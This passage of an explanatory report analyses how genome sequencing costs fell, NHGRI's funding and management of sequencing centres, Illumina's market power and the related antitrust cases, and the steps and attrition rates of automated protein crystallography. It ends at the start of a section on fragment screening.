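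A second discrepancy is that Wetterstrand and LoTempio's table of genome costs differs from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's after 2015. For May 2016, the first table lists $4,046 per genome and the second lists $1,176. But Wetterstrand and LoTempio also give a price of 1.3 cents per megabase for that month, which works out at $1,170 per genome. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's table is therefore the one to use.

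The slowdown is easy to miss on the usual graph, which has a logarithmic scale and a line for Moore's law starting from the cost in 2001. Sequencing a genome cost about 1/600 of the Moore's law figure in October 2015 and about 1/150 in May 2022, so the cost fell more slowly than Moore's law over that period. If the cost had kept pace with Moore's law from October 2011, a genome would have cost about $200 in May 2022 instead of $525.

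The centres used the cheaper sequencing mainly to collect more data. They produced about 30,000 megabases in the quarter ending October 2007 and about 105 million in the quarter ending October 2011, roughly 3,450 times as much. Multiplying each quarter's output by its cost per megabase gives production spending of about $12 million in the first and $9 million in the second. Gustafson had observed the same pattern in computing.

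### The prices of 2026

Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that anyone will draw a single curve for the years since. Sequencing has spread from a few large centres to many research groups, and machines from different companies produce different kinds of data. The remaining evidence is manufacturers' list prices, which have continued to fall.

Ultima Genomics (2025) cut its price by a fifth in February 2025, to 24 cents per million reads, and advertised an $80 genome. In October 2026, it announced a $60 genome. According to its product page *Germline Genetics*, the $60 is an average at list price over four wafers, or 60 cents per gigabase (a thousand megabases). By the company's output figures, four wafers are enough for roughly 200 genomes.

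Element Biosciences (2026) announced VITARI, a benchtop machine that can sequence a genome for $100, with deliveries to begin in the second half of 2026. The company did not itemise the $100. Complete Genomics (2026) advertises the same price for its DNBSEQ-T7+, based on $1 per gigabase. Complete Genomics and Ultima both assume 100 gigabases per genome, slightly more than the 90 in NHGRI's formula.

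Roche (2026) launched Axelios 1 in June. *Roche Axelios1 Run Pricing* reports a charge of $2,400 per run, or $150 per genome at the 16 genomes per run given in Roche's *AXELIOS 1 Launch Brochure* (2026). The charge assumes that the laboratory uses each sensor chip 20 times. It was unclear in March who would pay if a chip failed sooner, though Roche's data suggested that early failure is rare. The $150 is for the more accurate two-strand method. The blogger Nava Whiteford calculated that reading a single strand on the same machine would cost about $30 per genome, so the price depends heavily on the accuracy the buyer needs.

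Illumina charges more, with a list price of $200 for a genome on its NovaSeq X machines, according to SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform*. Illumina lists its new TruPath product at $395, including all consumables and data analysis. The extra $195 pays for TruPath's long-range information as well as the analysis. PacBio advertises long-read genomes for less than $300, but only with discounts for customers who sequence 5,000 genomes a year.

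Most of these prices exclude the cost of buying the machine. One can estimate that cost per genome by spreading the purchase price over three years, as NHGRI did, and assuming that the machine is always busy. *Germline Genetics* does not give a price for the sequencer, but in February Ultima Genomics advertised its UG200 series from $850,000 and said the smaller model could sequence 30,000 genomes a year. Roche's machine costs $750,000 and comparable Illumina machines about $1 million, according to *Guggenheim maintains Illumina stock Buy rating following Roche's AXELIOS pricing* (2025).

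| Product | Advertised price per genome | Price of the machine | Machine cost per genome at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultima UG200 | $60 | from $850,000 | about $9 |
| Complete Genomics DNBSEQ-T7+ | $100 | $800,000 | about $10 |
| Element VITARI | $100 | $689,000 | about $31 |
| Roche Axelios 1 | $150 | $750,000 | about $15 |
| Illumina TruPath | $395 | about $1 million | about $57 |

The last column uses the companies' stated output, except for VITARI, which uses SanDiegOmics' estimate of about 30 genomes in a 36-hour run. For Roche, it assumes four runs a day, five days a week. The amounts are small only because the machines sequence so many genomes. A laboratory that bought the $850,000 Ultima machine and sequenced 1,000 genomes a year would spend about $283 per genome on the machine alone, nearly five times the advertised price per genome. MGI Tech does include depreciation in its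 price of under $100 for the DNBSEQ-T20×2, which can sequence up to 50,000 genomes a year.

A small laboratory can't get the low 2026 prices for whole human genomes by buying a small machine. Albert Vilella's price sheet, *Next-Generation-Sequencing.v1.3.22*, lists Illumina's iSeq 100 at $19,900, but the reagents for a 30-fold human genome on it would cost about $34,750, and it could finish only six such genomes in a year. Illumina sells the iSeq for much smaller jobs. The low prices are available only to laboratories that have thousands of samples or send their samples to a laboratory that does.

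### Why list prices do not continue the NHGRI series

NHGRI's figure of $525 per genome in May 2022 included labour, machines and overhead, whereas Ultima's $60 is a manufacturer's price and mostly covers what the manufacturer sells. Adding the $60 to the end of NHGRI's curve would show the cost of a genome falling almost ninefold since May 2022, halving about every 17 months and once again falling faster than Moore's law would predict. Much of that apparent fall comes from the costs that Ultima's price leaves out.

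Comparing one company's prices over time avoids this problem. Ultima's fell from $80 to $60 in twenty months, a halving time of about four years. Two prices from one firm are weak evidence, but they fit the slow decline in NHGRI's last decade of data much better than they fit a new collapse in costs.

List prices also differ from what laboratories pay. Large customers negotiate discounts, and many laboratories stay with an expensive supplier because changing machines means retesting all their methods. J.P. Morgan analysts quoted by MedTech Dive called Illumina's clinical customers "sticky" and found that those moving to its NovaSeq X had no urgent plans to switch suppliers. When a cheaper rival enters the market, the average price laboratories pay can therefore take much longer to fall than the lowest available price.

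These companies also do not all mean quite the same thing by a genome. In an internal analysis, Illumina (2025) pointed out that Ultima had measured its accuracy on a standard test set after excluding 4.2 percent of the genome. On the full set, Illumina counted 22 times as many errors involving missing or extra bases from Ultima's UG 100 as from its own machine. Illumina has an obvious interest in this result, and Ultima has since brought out a new machine and new chemistry. Still, a buyer whose patients have mutations in the excluded regions would want to know about the exclusion before comparing prices.

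The list prices do show that whole-genome sequencing now competes on price with cruder tests. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand give a price of about $50 for a genotyping chip, which tests a person's DNA at nearly two million chosen positions. For a study large enough to get the $60 price, the supplies for reading almost the whole genome now cost only slightly more than those for testing less than a tenth of a percent of it.

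### The cost of an answer

Patients and most researchers want to know what a genome means, which costs more than producing the reads. Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genome sequencing to the public in August for $599, ten times Ultima's price for the supplies. The company also has to pay for sample collection, staff and a laboratory that meets clinical standards. Its retail price is only a rough guide to cost, since a company may add a large profit or sell at a loss to attract customers.

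Those standards are considerably higher than the ones for research, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. Comparing a tumour with healthy tissue requires two samples and sometimes takes more than 90-fold coverage, which is at least three times as much sequence per sample as NHGRI's standard genome.

Storage is a smaller cost, but it recurs every year. Sequencing a genome at 30-fold coverage produces 90 billion letters, each with a quality score. If a letter and its score each take one byte, the file is 180 gigabytes before compression. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $43 a year, so two years would cost more than Ultima charges for the sequencing supplies. Compression reduces this considerably, and some laboratories may find it cheaper to keep the DNA and sequence it again.

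Interpretation is harder to price because the work depends on the question. Software can do nearly all of it in a study that looks for the same known variant in every participant. A child with an unexplained disease may need a specialist to check each suspicious variant against the medical literature. If that takes three hours at $100 an hour, it adds $300 to the $60 for supplies, and even free supplies would reduce the total by only a sixth.

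## The public money, large buyers and competition behind cheap sequencing

In the mid-1980s the best-equipped laboratories could sequence only about 1,000 bases a day, according to *The Human Genome Project* (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, 2003). At that rate, one laboratory would have needed more than 8,000 years to sequence the human genome once. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a large British charity, still committed to paying for the work through the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990. By January 2000 the project's 20 centres were together sequencing 1,000 bases a second.

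### The Human Genome Project as a buyer

NHGRI's sequencing budget rose from $23 million in 1996 to a peak of $199 million in 2002, then fell to $60 million by 2020, according to *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. Twelve centres shared the budget in 2000, but three of them received more than four-fifths of it in 2002. From 2008 to 2015, those three were the only centres it funded.

A centre could meet its targets and still be phased out. Collins and colleagues, who ran the project for its three main funders, describe phasing out centres that fell short of the most ambitious levels of output and efficiency. One goal was to produce finished sequence, with gaps closed and errors checked, for no more than 25 cents a base. By November 2002 the cost had fallen to about 9 cents.

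The centres also had to help one another. From 1998 the five largest held a weekly conference call, which was "somewhat prickly" at first because they had been competing for the same money a few months earlier. They took turns presenting improvements in automation, laboratory procedure or software. In one quality exercise, two other centres checked randomly chosen files from each centre.

NHGRI funded the centres through cooperative agreements, which let its staff coordinate the work and change plans along the way. An ordinary research grant would have given it less control, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency to which NHGRI belongs, usually asks a grant holder for one report a year and has little say in the work. A contract would have given NHGRI more power than a grant, but NHGRI would have had to specify the product at the start, which was impractical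 when the machines might change before the work was done.

From October 2001 the centres reported their output and costs every six months, and from 2004 every three. In 2005 they began listing the machines they were using. NHGRI often collected figures on new models before the centres put them into production, so it could compare machines as well as centres.

Manufacturers gained a few very large customers. In autumn 1998 the Sanger Centre in England bought 30 capillary machines from Applied Biosystems at $300,000 each, and Eric Lander's centre in Massachusetts bought 125, according to the magazine Limn. If both centres paid that price, the two orders came to $46.5 million. The centres were in a hurry partly because Celera Genomics had been founded that year to sequence the human genome privately. Applied Biosystems sold about $1 billion of sequencing machines in 1999.

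The new machines worked badly in large-scale production for the first few months. Jeffery Schloss, who managed NHGRI's grants for sequencing technology, explains in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (2026) that large centres were useful at this stage because they employed engineers who could find a machine's faults, report them to the manufacturer, and then help other laboratories adopt the improved version. The geneticist Richard Myers, who visited a Motorola phone factory with colleagues to study its assembly line, recalled that any change to a working pipeline disrupted production. Most groups therefore needed a separate development team that was close enough to production to know which step was slowing it down.

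Once the human genome was finished, many of the next projects were too small to occupy a large centre for the three to five years of a typical grant. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand explain in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* that NHGRI therefore began paying for general sequencing capacity in 2003 and recruited outside scientists to advise on what to sequence. This kept expensive machines busy and let biologists with good questions use sequencing without building their own centre.

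It is hard to say how much money this style of management saved. Collins and colleagues were judging their own work, and nobody ran a second public genome project on ordinary grants for comparison. The best evidence is that the cost of a genome fell 13-fold between 2001 and 2007, while the centres kept using the same basic kind of machine.

### A price target for machines that did not yet exist

When the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, Sanger sequencing was still dominant, and its rivals were mostly older ideas that nobody had fully developed, according to *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020). In 2004, NHGRI started a grant programme for new methods, usually called the $1,000-genome programme. It aimed to cut the cost of sequencing a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five.

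By 2014 the programme had awarded about $230 million to 97 groups in universities and companies, including $7 million to 454 Life Sciences and $6.6 million to PacBio. NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres from 2004 to 2013 totalled about $1.2 billion, so it spent roughly five times as much on producing sequence as on this effort to invent better machines.

Schloss describes projects that ranged from lower-risk work on shrinking and automating Sanger's method to higher-risk work on reading DNA through nanopores. The grants had timelines and milestones, and NHGRI staff managed them actively. Grant holders, some from rival companies, met every year to share results.

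The programme also drew in outsiders. By Schloss's count, 35 of the 67 lead investigators who won awards between 2004 and 2013 had never received NIH research funding before. NIH had prepared for such applicants early in the Human Genome Project by creating a separate review panel for genome research, because some officials worried that its usual reviewers would not appreciate proposals to build tools. A former NIH official recalled the attitude that a laboratory could develop technology "on a back burner" and did not need a whole grant for it.

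PacBio shows what the grants could do. A team at Cornell University that included physicists and biologists developed the tiny holes in which PacBio's machines record a single polymerase at work. Stephen Turner, one of the physicists, led the company, which was formed to commercialise the idea. It won a small-business grant and then awards from the $1,000-genome programme, and sold its first sequencer in 2011.

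The programme's role at 454 is less clear. The company published results from a working machine in 2005, only a year after the programme began, so the programme may have helped improve the machine but can't have started the work.

Costs fell roughly as fast as the programme had hoped. In April 2004 NHGRI put the cost of a human genome at $20.4 million. The cost was less than a hundredth of that by April 2009 and less than a ten-thousandth by July 2015, about a year later than hoped. It first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

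The machines that did most to lower costs came from Solexa, so the programme did not necessarily cause the fall. *The Invention of Next-Generation Sequencing* (Tsai, 2024) describes how scientific curiosity, public funding and luck contributed to the company's early research, while private investment, patents, licensing and lawsuits mattered more once Solexa was turning the idea into a product. Solexa launched its machine in 2006, and Illumina bought the company the next year. *The future of sequencing* (Greenleaf and Sidow, 2014) says that NHGRI's investments "seeded" much of the progress in sequencing, which seems a fair description of what public money contributed.

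### Failed firms and the bet on nanopores

Critics of the programme pointed out that many of the companies it funded had failed and that much of its money had gone to nanopores. This was a reasonable complaint in early 2014. That February, Schloss gave a conference talk on technologies that NHGRI's programme had supported, including 454, SOLiD and Helicos. NHGRI's own centres had stopped reporting figures for 454 and SOLiD a year earlier. In 2008 Helicos had become the first company to sell a machine that read single molecules, but now only one firm, which sequences samples for researchers, uses descendants of that machine.

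Nanopore sequencing looked promising but unproven at the same conference. A researcher from the Broad Institute presented reads from Oxford Nanopore's device. They averaged more than 5,000 bases but contained many errors. The company had converted the raw signals into letters itself, so the test was not fully independent.

Defenders of the programme replied that other firms had absorbed the failed companies' ideas and staff. Technology does change hands in this industry. BGI, a Chinese genomics company, bought Complete Genomics in 2013 and launched a sequencer based on its technology two years later. But this is a weak defence of the programme, because almost every failed company leaves behind some patents and some people who find other jobs, even if the programme that funded it achieved very little.

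The later history of nanopores is a better defence. David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea in 1989. NHGRI gave them a grant for it in 1995 and went on supporting them and other groups for two decades. Oxford Nanopore received no money directly from NHGRI, but it licensed technology from many of the scientists who had. Its reads are now about 99 percent accurate. Roche's Axelios 1 also uses nanopores, and its list price per genome is lower than Illumina's standard price. Ten years into the programme was too early to judge the nanopore grants by the products on sale.

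### One dominant seller after another

Applied Biosystems brought out the first automatic sequencer in 1987 and led the market for Sanger machines. It had some competition from Amersham, which also sold capillary sequencers to the genome centres. In the last six years of the Sanger period, the cost of a genome halved about every 20 months.

Several companies then brought massively parallel machines to market within a few years, but competition soon narrowed. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reported in *Anticipated acquisition by Illumina, Inc. of Pacific Biosciences of California, Inc* (2019) that Illumina had been the largest supplier since around 2008 and had an estimated 75 percent of revenue from the new machines by 2010.

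The CMA was investigating because Illumina had agreed in November 2018 to buy PacBio for about $1.2 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also objected. Its complaint, *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated and Pacific Biosciences of California, Incorporated* (2019), put Illumina's share of the US market at over 80 percent since at least 2013 and over 90 percent since 2015. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares, which gives 10,000 for a complete monopoly. US guidelines at the time set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 2,500, and the FTC calculated 8,290 for this market.

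The complaint also alleged that Illumina had raised prices profitably without losing sales to other sequencer makers. It attributed much of the lack of competition to patents. Illumina held hundreds of US patents, and its infringement claims deterred BGI from selling in the United States. BGI said it had installed about 1,000 machines in 16 countries. Only one new company, Oxford Nanopore, had entered the US market since 2013 and stayed.

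No judge ruled on these allegations. The companies abandoned the merger on 2 January 2020, according to the FTC's summary of the case.

### Market power or physical limits

The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen more slowly than Moore's law since late 2011, and Illumina has had few serious rivals for most of that time. The lack of competition may have caused the slowdown, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

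In 2019 the CMA observed from NHGRI data that the cost of sequencing a genome had been fairly flat for four years. Illumina and PacBio objected that the data measured total costs at particular institutions, on any machine, rather than the cost of sequencing on Illumina's latest model. They also argued that the figures fluctuated because the number of samples varied. The CMA answered that the cost per megabase showed no downward trend either, and that Illumina used the same NHGRI data on its own website, in a chart that stopped at the start of 2016. Later figures suggest the cost was still falling, but slowly.

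The dates are weaker evidence against Illumina than they seem. Illumina already had about three-quarters of the revenue in 2010, yet the cost of a genome fell sixfold between January 2010 and October 2011. Illumina's own HiSeq X Ten caused the sudden drop of two-thirds in 2015, when the company had about 90 percent of the US market, according to the FTC. A dominant firm could evidently cut costs quickly and sometimes had reason to, perhaps because cheaper genomes would bring in many more customers.

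Some slowdown was also unavoidable. If the cost had kept halving every five months after October 2011, sequencing a genome would have cost a small fraction of a cent by 2022, including labour and overhead, which no amount of competition could have achieved. The steep fall came largely from replacing one kind of machine with another, which laboratories could do only once. It is harder to explain why the cost then fell more slowly than Moore's law.

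PacBio's record shows that sequencing as a whole had not reached a physical limit. The supplies for an accurate human genome on its machines cost $360,000 in 2015 and $6,750 in 2019, so the cost halved about every eight months, while costs for Illumina's customers changed little. But PacBio started from a far higher price and used a different method, so its progress does not show how much cheaper short reads could have become in those years.

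Companies that entered the market later provide better evidence. In 2022 Ultima Genomics unveiled its technology and the patent barrier to BGI weakened. That May a Delaware jury found that Illumina had infringed Complete Genomics patents and awarded about $334 million in damages. In July Illumina agreed to pay $325 million to settle the US lawsuits between the two sides, and both promised not to bring new patent or antitrust claims against each other in the US for three years. By late 2026 Ultima, Complete Genomics, Element Biosciences and Roche were advertising genomes for less than Illumina's standard list price of $200.

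These companies use several designs, so $200 was probably well above the lowest price that the technology allowed. The comparison is imperfect, however, because new companies may sell at a loss to win customers, and large customers get discounts from Illumina's list price. The cheaper machines also depend on years of engineering, so their prices in 2026 do not prove that anyone could have matched them in 2016.

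NHGRI's last cost figure, for May 2022, was about 2.6 times what it would have been if the cost had kept pace with Moore's law from October 2011. Illumina's list price in 2026 is two to three times those of its three cheapest rivals. These gaps are similar in size, so on this rough comparison weak competition could in principle account for most of the shortfall against Moore's law. It probably accounts for less, because NHGRI's figure includes wages and overhead, which would not have fallen with the price of Illumina's supplies.

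Public buyers had also lost much of their influence by then. The CMA cited estimates that the world spent $4 billion to $5 billion a year on sequencing. NHGRI's sequencing budget in 2019 was $60 million, little more than 1 percent of that total. NHGRI could no longer put the kind of pressure on a manufacturer that a few genome centres could in 1998.

There is fairly good evidence that limited competition kept prices higher than they needed to be by the 2020s. The evidence that more competition would have prevented the slowdown after 2011 is much weaker. Comparing prices in countries where BGI could sell its machines with prices in countries where patents kept it out would be a better test than looking at the timing of Illumina's rise.

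## How automated crystallography gets from a gene to a protein structure

By 2000, genome centres were finding genes much faster than structural biologists could determine the shapes of the proteins those genes encode. Structural genomics was an attempt to catch up by using production-line methods to determine structures in large numbers. *The JCSG high-throughput structural biology pipeline* (Elsliger, Deacon and colleagues, 2010) describes the Joint Center for Structural Genomics (JCSG) in California, one of the four large US production centres. The centre was producing 100 new structures a year by 2005 and more than 200 a few years later.

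Proteins are harder to process in bulk than DNA. All DNA has nearly the same chemistry, so one library preparation works for almost any genome. Proteins differ in how well they dissolve, how stable they are and whether they stick together, so a procedure that works for one protein often fails for another. Each step of a crystallography pipeline therefore loses some of the proteins that enter it.

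### From the gene to a crystal

Scientists choose target proteins with help from software. At the JCSG, programs estimated from a protein's sequence how likely it was to survive the later steps. The US centres mostly chose members of large protein families in which few or no structures were known, because one structure can serve as a rough guide to the structures of related proteins. Different groups often picked similar proteins. *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004) analysed 16 months of published target lists and found that 61 percent of the proteins were at least 30 percent identical in sequence to another target. Some of this overlap was probably deliberate, since a centre can improve its chances by trying several relatives of the same protein.

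The next step is cloning. Staff, or robots working on trays of samples, copy the gene and insert it into a ring of DNA that bacteria, usually *Escherichia coli*, can carry. The copying may fail or introduce errors. The JCSG found the existing methods too expensive and inflexible, so it developed its own. It also cloned several versions of the gene, called constructs, for each target. Some left out parts of the protein that might interfere with later steps.

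The bacteria then express the gene, or make the protein. Some make very little, and others make a protein that folds wrongly and clumps together. The JCSG first grew tiny test batches and measured how the protein behaved to choose which constructs to grow in larger batches. Most of its structures were of bacterial proteins, the kind it had used to build and test the pipeline.

To purify the protein, staff or machines break open the bacteria and pass the contents through a column that holds the protein while most other molecules wash through. This works best if the cloning step has added a short tag that the column binds. Even then, the protein may fall apart or clump once it is pure and concentrated.

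The next step is to crystallize the protein, because a single molecule scatters X-rays too weakly to measure. In a crystal, a huge number of copies line up in a regular pattern and their signals add together. Nobody can reliably predict which conditions will make a given protein crystallize, so laboratories try many. A robot mixes small drops of protein with different solutions of salts, polymers and other chemicals, and the drops stand for days or weeks. The JCSG used drops measured in billionths of a litre, which saved protein and gave faster results. It also used records of earlier trials to narrow the set of solutions it tried first.

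Cameras photograph the drops, and a person or a program looks for crystals. *CHiMP* describes deep-learning tools for this task. Many drops stay clear or fill with shapeless precipitate, and some crystals are too small or disordered to be useful. A robot makes each attempt cheaper, but it can't help much if flexible parts of the protein prevent regular packing. In such cases the JCSG returned to an earlier step and tried another construct, a process it called salvage.

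### From the crystal to diffraction data

A person usually lifts the crystal out of its drop under a microscope, using a tiny loop on the end of a pin, and plunges it into liquid nitrogen. Some crystals crack or dry out in the process. Cooling lets a crystal tolerate about a hundred times as much radiation and makes it easier to ship, according to Wang (2025), in *Evolution of macromolecular crystallography beamlines at the Swiss Light Source and SwissFEL*.

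Machines now do part of this work. The Australian Synchrotron has planned to add a motorised stage that makes harvesting and freezing about four times as fast. Some X-ray stations avoid harvesting by measuring crystals in the plates where they grew, but the plate limits how far the crystal can turn. At the BioMAX station in Lund, Sweden, a crystal in a plate can turn only 30 degrees during data collection, so researchers may have to combine data from several crystals.

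Most frozen crystals go to a synchrotron, a ring-shaped machine in which circling electrons give off very bright X-rays. At a crystallography station on the ring, a robot arm takes a pin out of a tank of liquid nitrogen and places it in the beam. The tank holds several hundred pins, so nobody has to enter the shielded room between samples.

Svensson, Malbet-Monaco and colleagues (2015), in *Fully automatic characterization and data collection from crystals of biological macromolecules*, describe MASSIF-1, an X-ray station in Grenoble, France, that needs no operator. It photographs the loop holding the crystal from 12 angles, finds the loop's outline and divides the area into a grid. It then passes the loop through the beam and scores the X-ray pattern at each grid point. Next it moves the point with the strongest signal into the beam, turns the crystal by 90 degrees and scans again to locate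 the crystal in three dimensions. It normally takes four test images, calculates how much exposure the crystal can withstand, and collects the data while rotating it.

In early 2015, MASSIF-1 most often took just over six minutes to process a sample, and just over seven on average, not counting the time to mount the crystal. The first scan and the final data collection took nearly two minutes each. If the crystal gives no signal, MASSIF-1 removes it and goes on to the next. If the software can't work out a plan for collecting data, it uses standard settings, which sometimes still give useful results.

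Several stations have since become faster:

| Station | Year of report | Samples per hour |
|---|---|---|
| MASSIF-1, France | 2015 | about 8 on average |
| Swiss Light Source, three stations | 2023 | 12, 20 and 25 |
| Australian Synchrotron | 2024 | up to 40 in tests, with 93 percent success |
| AMX, United States | 2025 | 24 |
| BioMAX, Sweden | 2025 | about 20 over a peak day |
| P11, Germany | 2025 | about 30, but not yet unattended |

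The Swiss figures come from *SDU* (2023), which describes the software that runs the three stations. *Structural biology at the National Synchrotron Light Source II* (Aishima, Andi and colleagues, 2025) gives the rate for AMX, near New York. *Status and perspective of protein crystallography* (Gonzalez, Krojer and colleagues, 2025) gives the BioMAX rate, a peak of almost 500 datasets a day. *Status and implementation of the MXCuBE experiment control and ISPyB information system* (Gruzinov, 2025) gives about two minutes per sample for P11. Other stations are slower. BCSB, which runs automated stations in Berkeley, California, allows six minutes per sample when it plans users' time.

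Routine unattended work at X-ray stations has therefore become about three times faster in ten years, a small gain compared with sequencing. A sequencing machine reads billions of fragments in one run, but an X-ray station still handles crystals one at a time, and each needs a robot movement, a search to locate it and a measurement. The measurement is often no longer the slowest step. *Automated workflows for strategy computation and data collection at synchrotron beamlines* (Fogh, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a station can collect a full dataset from one crystal in under a minute. The AMX station needs another 35 seconds to exchange samples. At the P11 station, automatic centring takes about 18 seconds, the same as doing it by hand.

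The larger benefit is that the stations can run all night. Aishima and colleagues describe a schedule in which the machine works through up to 275 samples in 12 hours, and researchers then spend three hours on the difficult ones from their own offices. Data collected automatically can be as good as data collected manually. *Advances in macromolecular crystallography at the Photon Factory* compared the two for one protein under 13 conditions and found no significant difference in the detail obtained. The comparison covered only one protein, though, and the software has known weaknesses. At the Swiss Light Source, it selected the best part of a crystal by counting spots in the X-ray pattern, which could give a misleading result if the crystal was cracked or had another crystal beside it.

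People still deal with the exceptions. At BioMAX, serious errors stop the queue and trigger an email, and users can later remount doubtful samples and test them by hand, according to MAX IV, the laboratory that runs it. *Automation at the SLS 2.0 Macromolecular crystallography (MX) Beamlines* (Duan, Gotthard and colleagues, 2026) reports automation from sample exchange to data processing at the upgraded Swiss Light Source, and a plan to have AI restart the station after a fault so that staff can sleep.

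Automation has also changed who does the experiment. Fogh and colleagues write that the average user has become less skilled at getting the best results from the equipment. Many of AMX's users have never visited the station, so most of the expertise now lies with its staff and in its software.

### Why a brighter beam cannot replace a better crystal

X-rays damage the crystal while they produce the data, and the finest detail disappears first. For frozen crystals, Fogh and colleagues use a formula that simplifies to

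I/I₀ = exp(−D/2d²)

Here I/I₀ is the fraction of a spot's original intensity that remains, D is the absorbed dose in millions of grays (the gray is the standard unit of absorbed radiation), and d is the size, in ångströms, of the detail to which the spot contributes. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

By default, their software allows the intensity at the finest detail sought to fall to 25 percent. This permits a dose of about 25 million grays for detail of 3 ångströms, but only about 11 million for detail of 2 ångströms. A beam ten times as bright delivers the permitted dose in a tenth of the time but yields no more information from the crystal. In *Using dose aware and unattended data collection modes* (2025), Flaig, Romano and Aragao call radiation damage the primary limitation at bright stations.

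Users of Fogh and colleagues' software must still set the target level of detail for each sample. If the target is too high, the software plans for detail that the crystal cannot provide, and if it is too low, the experiment may miss detail that was there.

### The phase problem

The X-ray detector records a pattern of spots. Each spot comes from a wave that the whole crystal scattered in one direction. A wave has a height and a phase, which is the position of its crests. The detector measures the spot's brightness, which gives the wave's height but not its phase.

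Both are necessary because the map of the protein is a sum of waves. At a position with coordinates x, y and z, the density of electrons is

ρ(x, y, z) = (1/V) Σ |F| cos[2π(hx + ky + lz) − φ]

V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit. Each spot has three whole numbers, h, k and l, which set the direction and spacing of its wave. |F| is the wave's height, and φ is the missing phase. The sum runs over all the spots, often many thousands.

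A one-dimensional example shows how much the phases matter. Two waves have equal height, but one completes a single cycle across the repeating unit and the other completes two. If their crests coincide at the start of the unit, their sum has one tall peak there. If the second wave shifts by half its own cycle, the sum has two lower peaks, one about a fifth of the way in from each end. The first sum looks like one atom and the second like two, yet the detector would record the same brightnesses for both.

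One solution is to add atoms that scatter X-rays in an unusual way. Researchers used to soak crystals in heavy-metal compounds, which was laborious and often failed. From about 1990 they could instead grow the bacteria on a form of the amino acid methionine that contains selenium in place of sulfur. The bacteria build the selenium into the protein at known points in its sequence.

The researchers tune the X-rays to an energy at which selenium absorbs them strongly. Certain pairs of spots that would otherwise be equally bright then differ slightly. Software uses these differences to locate the selenium atoms, which is much easier than locating thousands of atoms at once. It then calculates approximate phases for the whole protein. Radiation damage or careless measurement can hide the small differences in brightness. The protein must also contain enough methionine and still fold and crystallize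 with selenium in it.

Molecular replacement avoids the extra atoms by using the known structure of a similar protein. Software rotates and shifts that structure inside the crystal's repeating unit until its predicted diffraction pattern resembles the measured one. The known structure then supplies starting phases. If it differs too much from the target, the search fails. Even when the search succeeds, the borrowed phases can make the new map look like the old protein where the two differ, an error that is harder to notice than a failed search.

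When the first crystallography station at the Swiss Light Source opened in 2001, about half of structures needed phases measured by experiment, according to Wang. That share fell as the public archive of structures grew and more proteins had a relative with a known structure. Now AI programs such as AlphaFold can predict a starting model from the sequence, and Wang writes that molecular replacement can solve nearly all structures. At AMX, software fits the AlphaFold model to new data without trying to measure phases.

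As a result, many laboratories can skip the difficult step of making a selenium version of the protein, but they still need a crystal.

### Building and checking the model

Once phases are available, software can calculate a map of electron density and fit a model of the amino acid chain into it. It then refines the model by adjusting the atoms to better match the measured spots. A better model gives better phases and a clearer map, so researchers repeat the process several times. Programs do much of this unaided when the data are good. Where the map is blurred, a person often has to decide how the chain runs, or whether to leave part of it out.

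*A low-cost, portable polarizing digital light microscope for monitoring crystal growth* gives a recent example of how much manual work can remain. The researchers collected the data remotely at a British synchrotron, then processed them manually, solved the structure by molecular replacement, and worked on the model by hand between rounds of automatic refinement.

A wrong model can fit the data fairly well if software can adjust it freely enough. Crystallographers therefore set aside a small share of the spots during refinement and test the finished model against them. They also check that bond lengths and angles are chemically reasonable. The JCSG had its own staff check each structure independently before depositing it in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive.

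On average, production lines took half as long as traditional laboratories to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure. *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* found no significant difference in average quality between the two groups' structures.

### How few targets survive

The same 2004 analysis found that a target had about a 45 percent chance of passing each of four steps, namely cloning, expression, purification and crystallization. About 80 percent of targets with diffraction data then yielded a crystal structure. The chance of passing all four of the earlier steps is

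0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.041

or about 4 percent. This loss of targets along the way is called attrition.

| Stage | Targets left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Chosen | 1,000 |
| Cloned | 450 |
| Expressed | 203 |
| Purified | 91 |
| Crystallized | 41 |
| Structure determined | 33 at most |

The last figure is a maximum because it assumes that every crystallized protein gives diffraction data, and many crystals don't diffract well enough.

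Suppose a centre starts 1,000 targets a year and tests 20 crystals of each of the 41 proteins that crystallize. At MASSIF-1's average of 440 seconds per sample, the 820 crystals take about 100 hours. A station ten times as fast would take about 10 hours, but the centre would still get at most 33 structures a year, because the same number of proteins would crystallize. Even if all 41 gave a structure, output would rise by only about a quarter.

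Improving the earlier steps raises output much more. If one of the four succeeded 90 percent of the time instead of 45, output would double. If all four rose to 60 percent, about 130 targets would crystallize instead of 41. The analysis found no clear bottleneck among the four, so no single machine could have solved the problem. The JCSG likewise attributed the doubling of its output to many improvements at every stage, including better choice of targets.

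Trying several constructs, or versions, of a protein also improves the odds of getting a crystal. If five versions each had an independent 4.1 percent chance of crystallizing, the chance of at least one crystallizing would be 1 − 0.959⁵, or about 19 percent. The real gain is smaller because versions of the same protein tend to fail for the same reasons, and making five versions costs more than making one.

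The success rates are more than twenty years old, and centres have improved on some of them. The calculation also treats the X-ray step as separate from the others, which isn't quite true. Researchers can use quick tests to find out which crystals are worth improving. They can also use a very narrow, bright beam to get data from crystals that were once too small. Aishima and colleagues have collected datasets from crystals only 1 to 3 thousandths of a millimetre across. With a wider beam, they might have spent months trying to grow larger ones. The X-ray station can therefore yield structures of new proteins by working with worse crystals, but doing the same measurement faster adds very few.

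### Fragment screening

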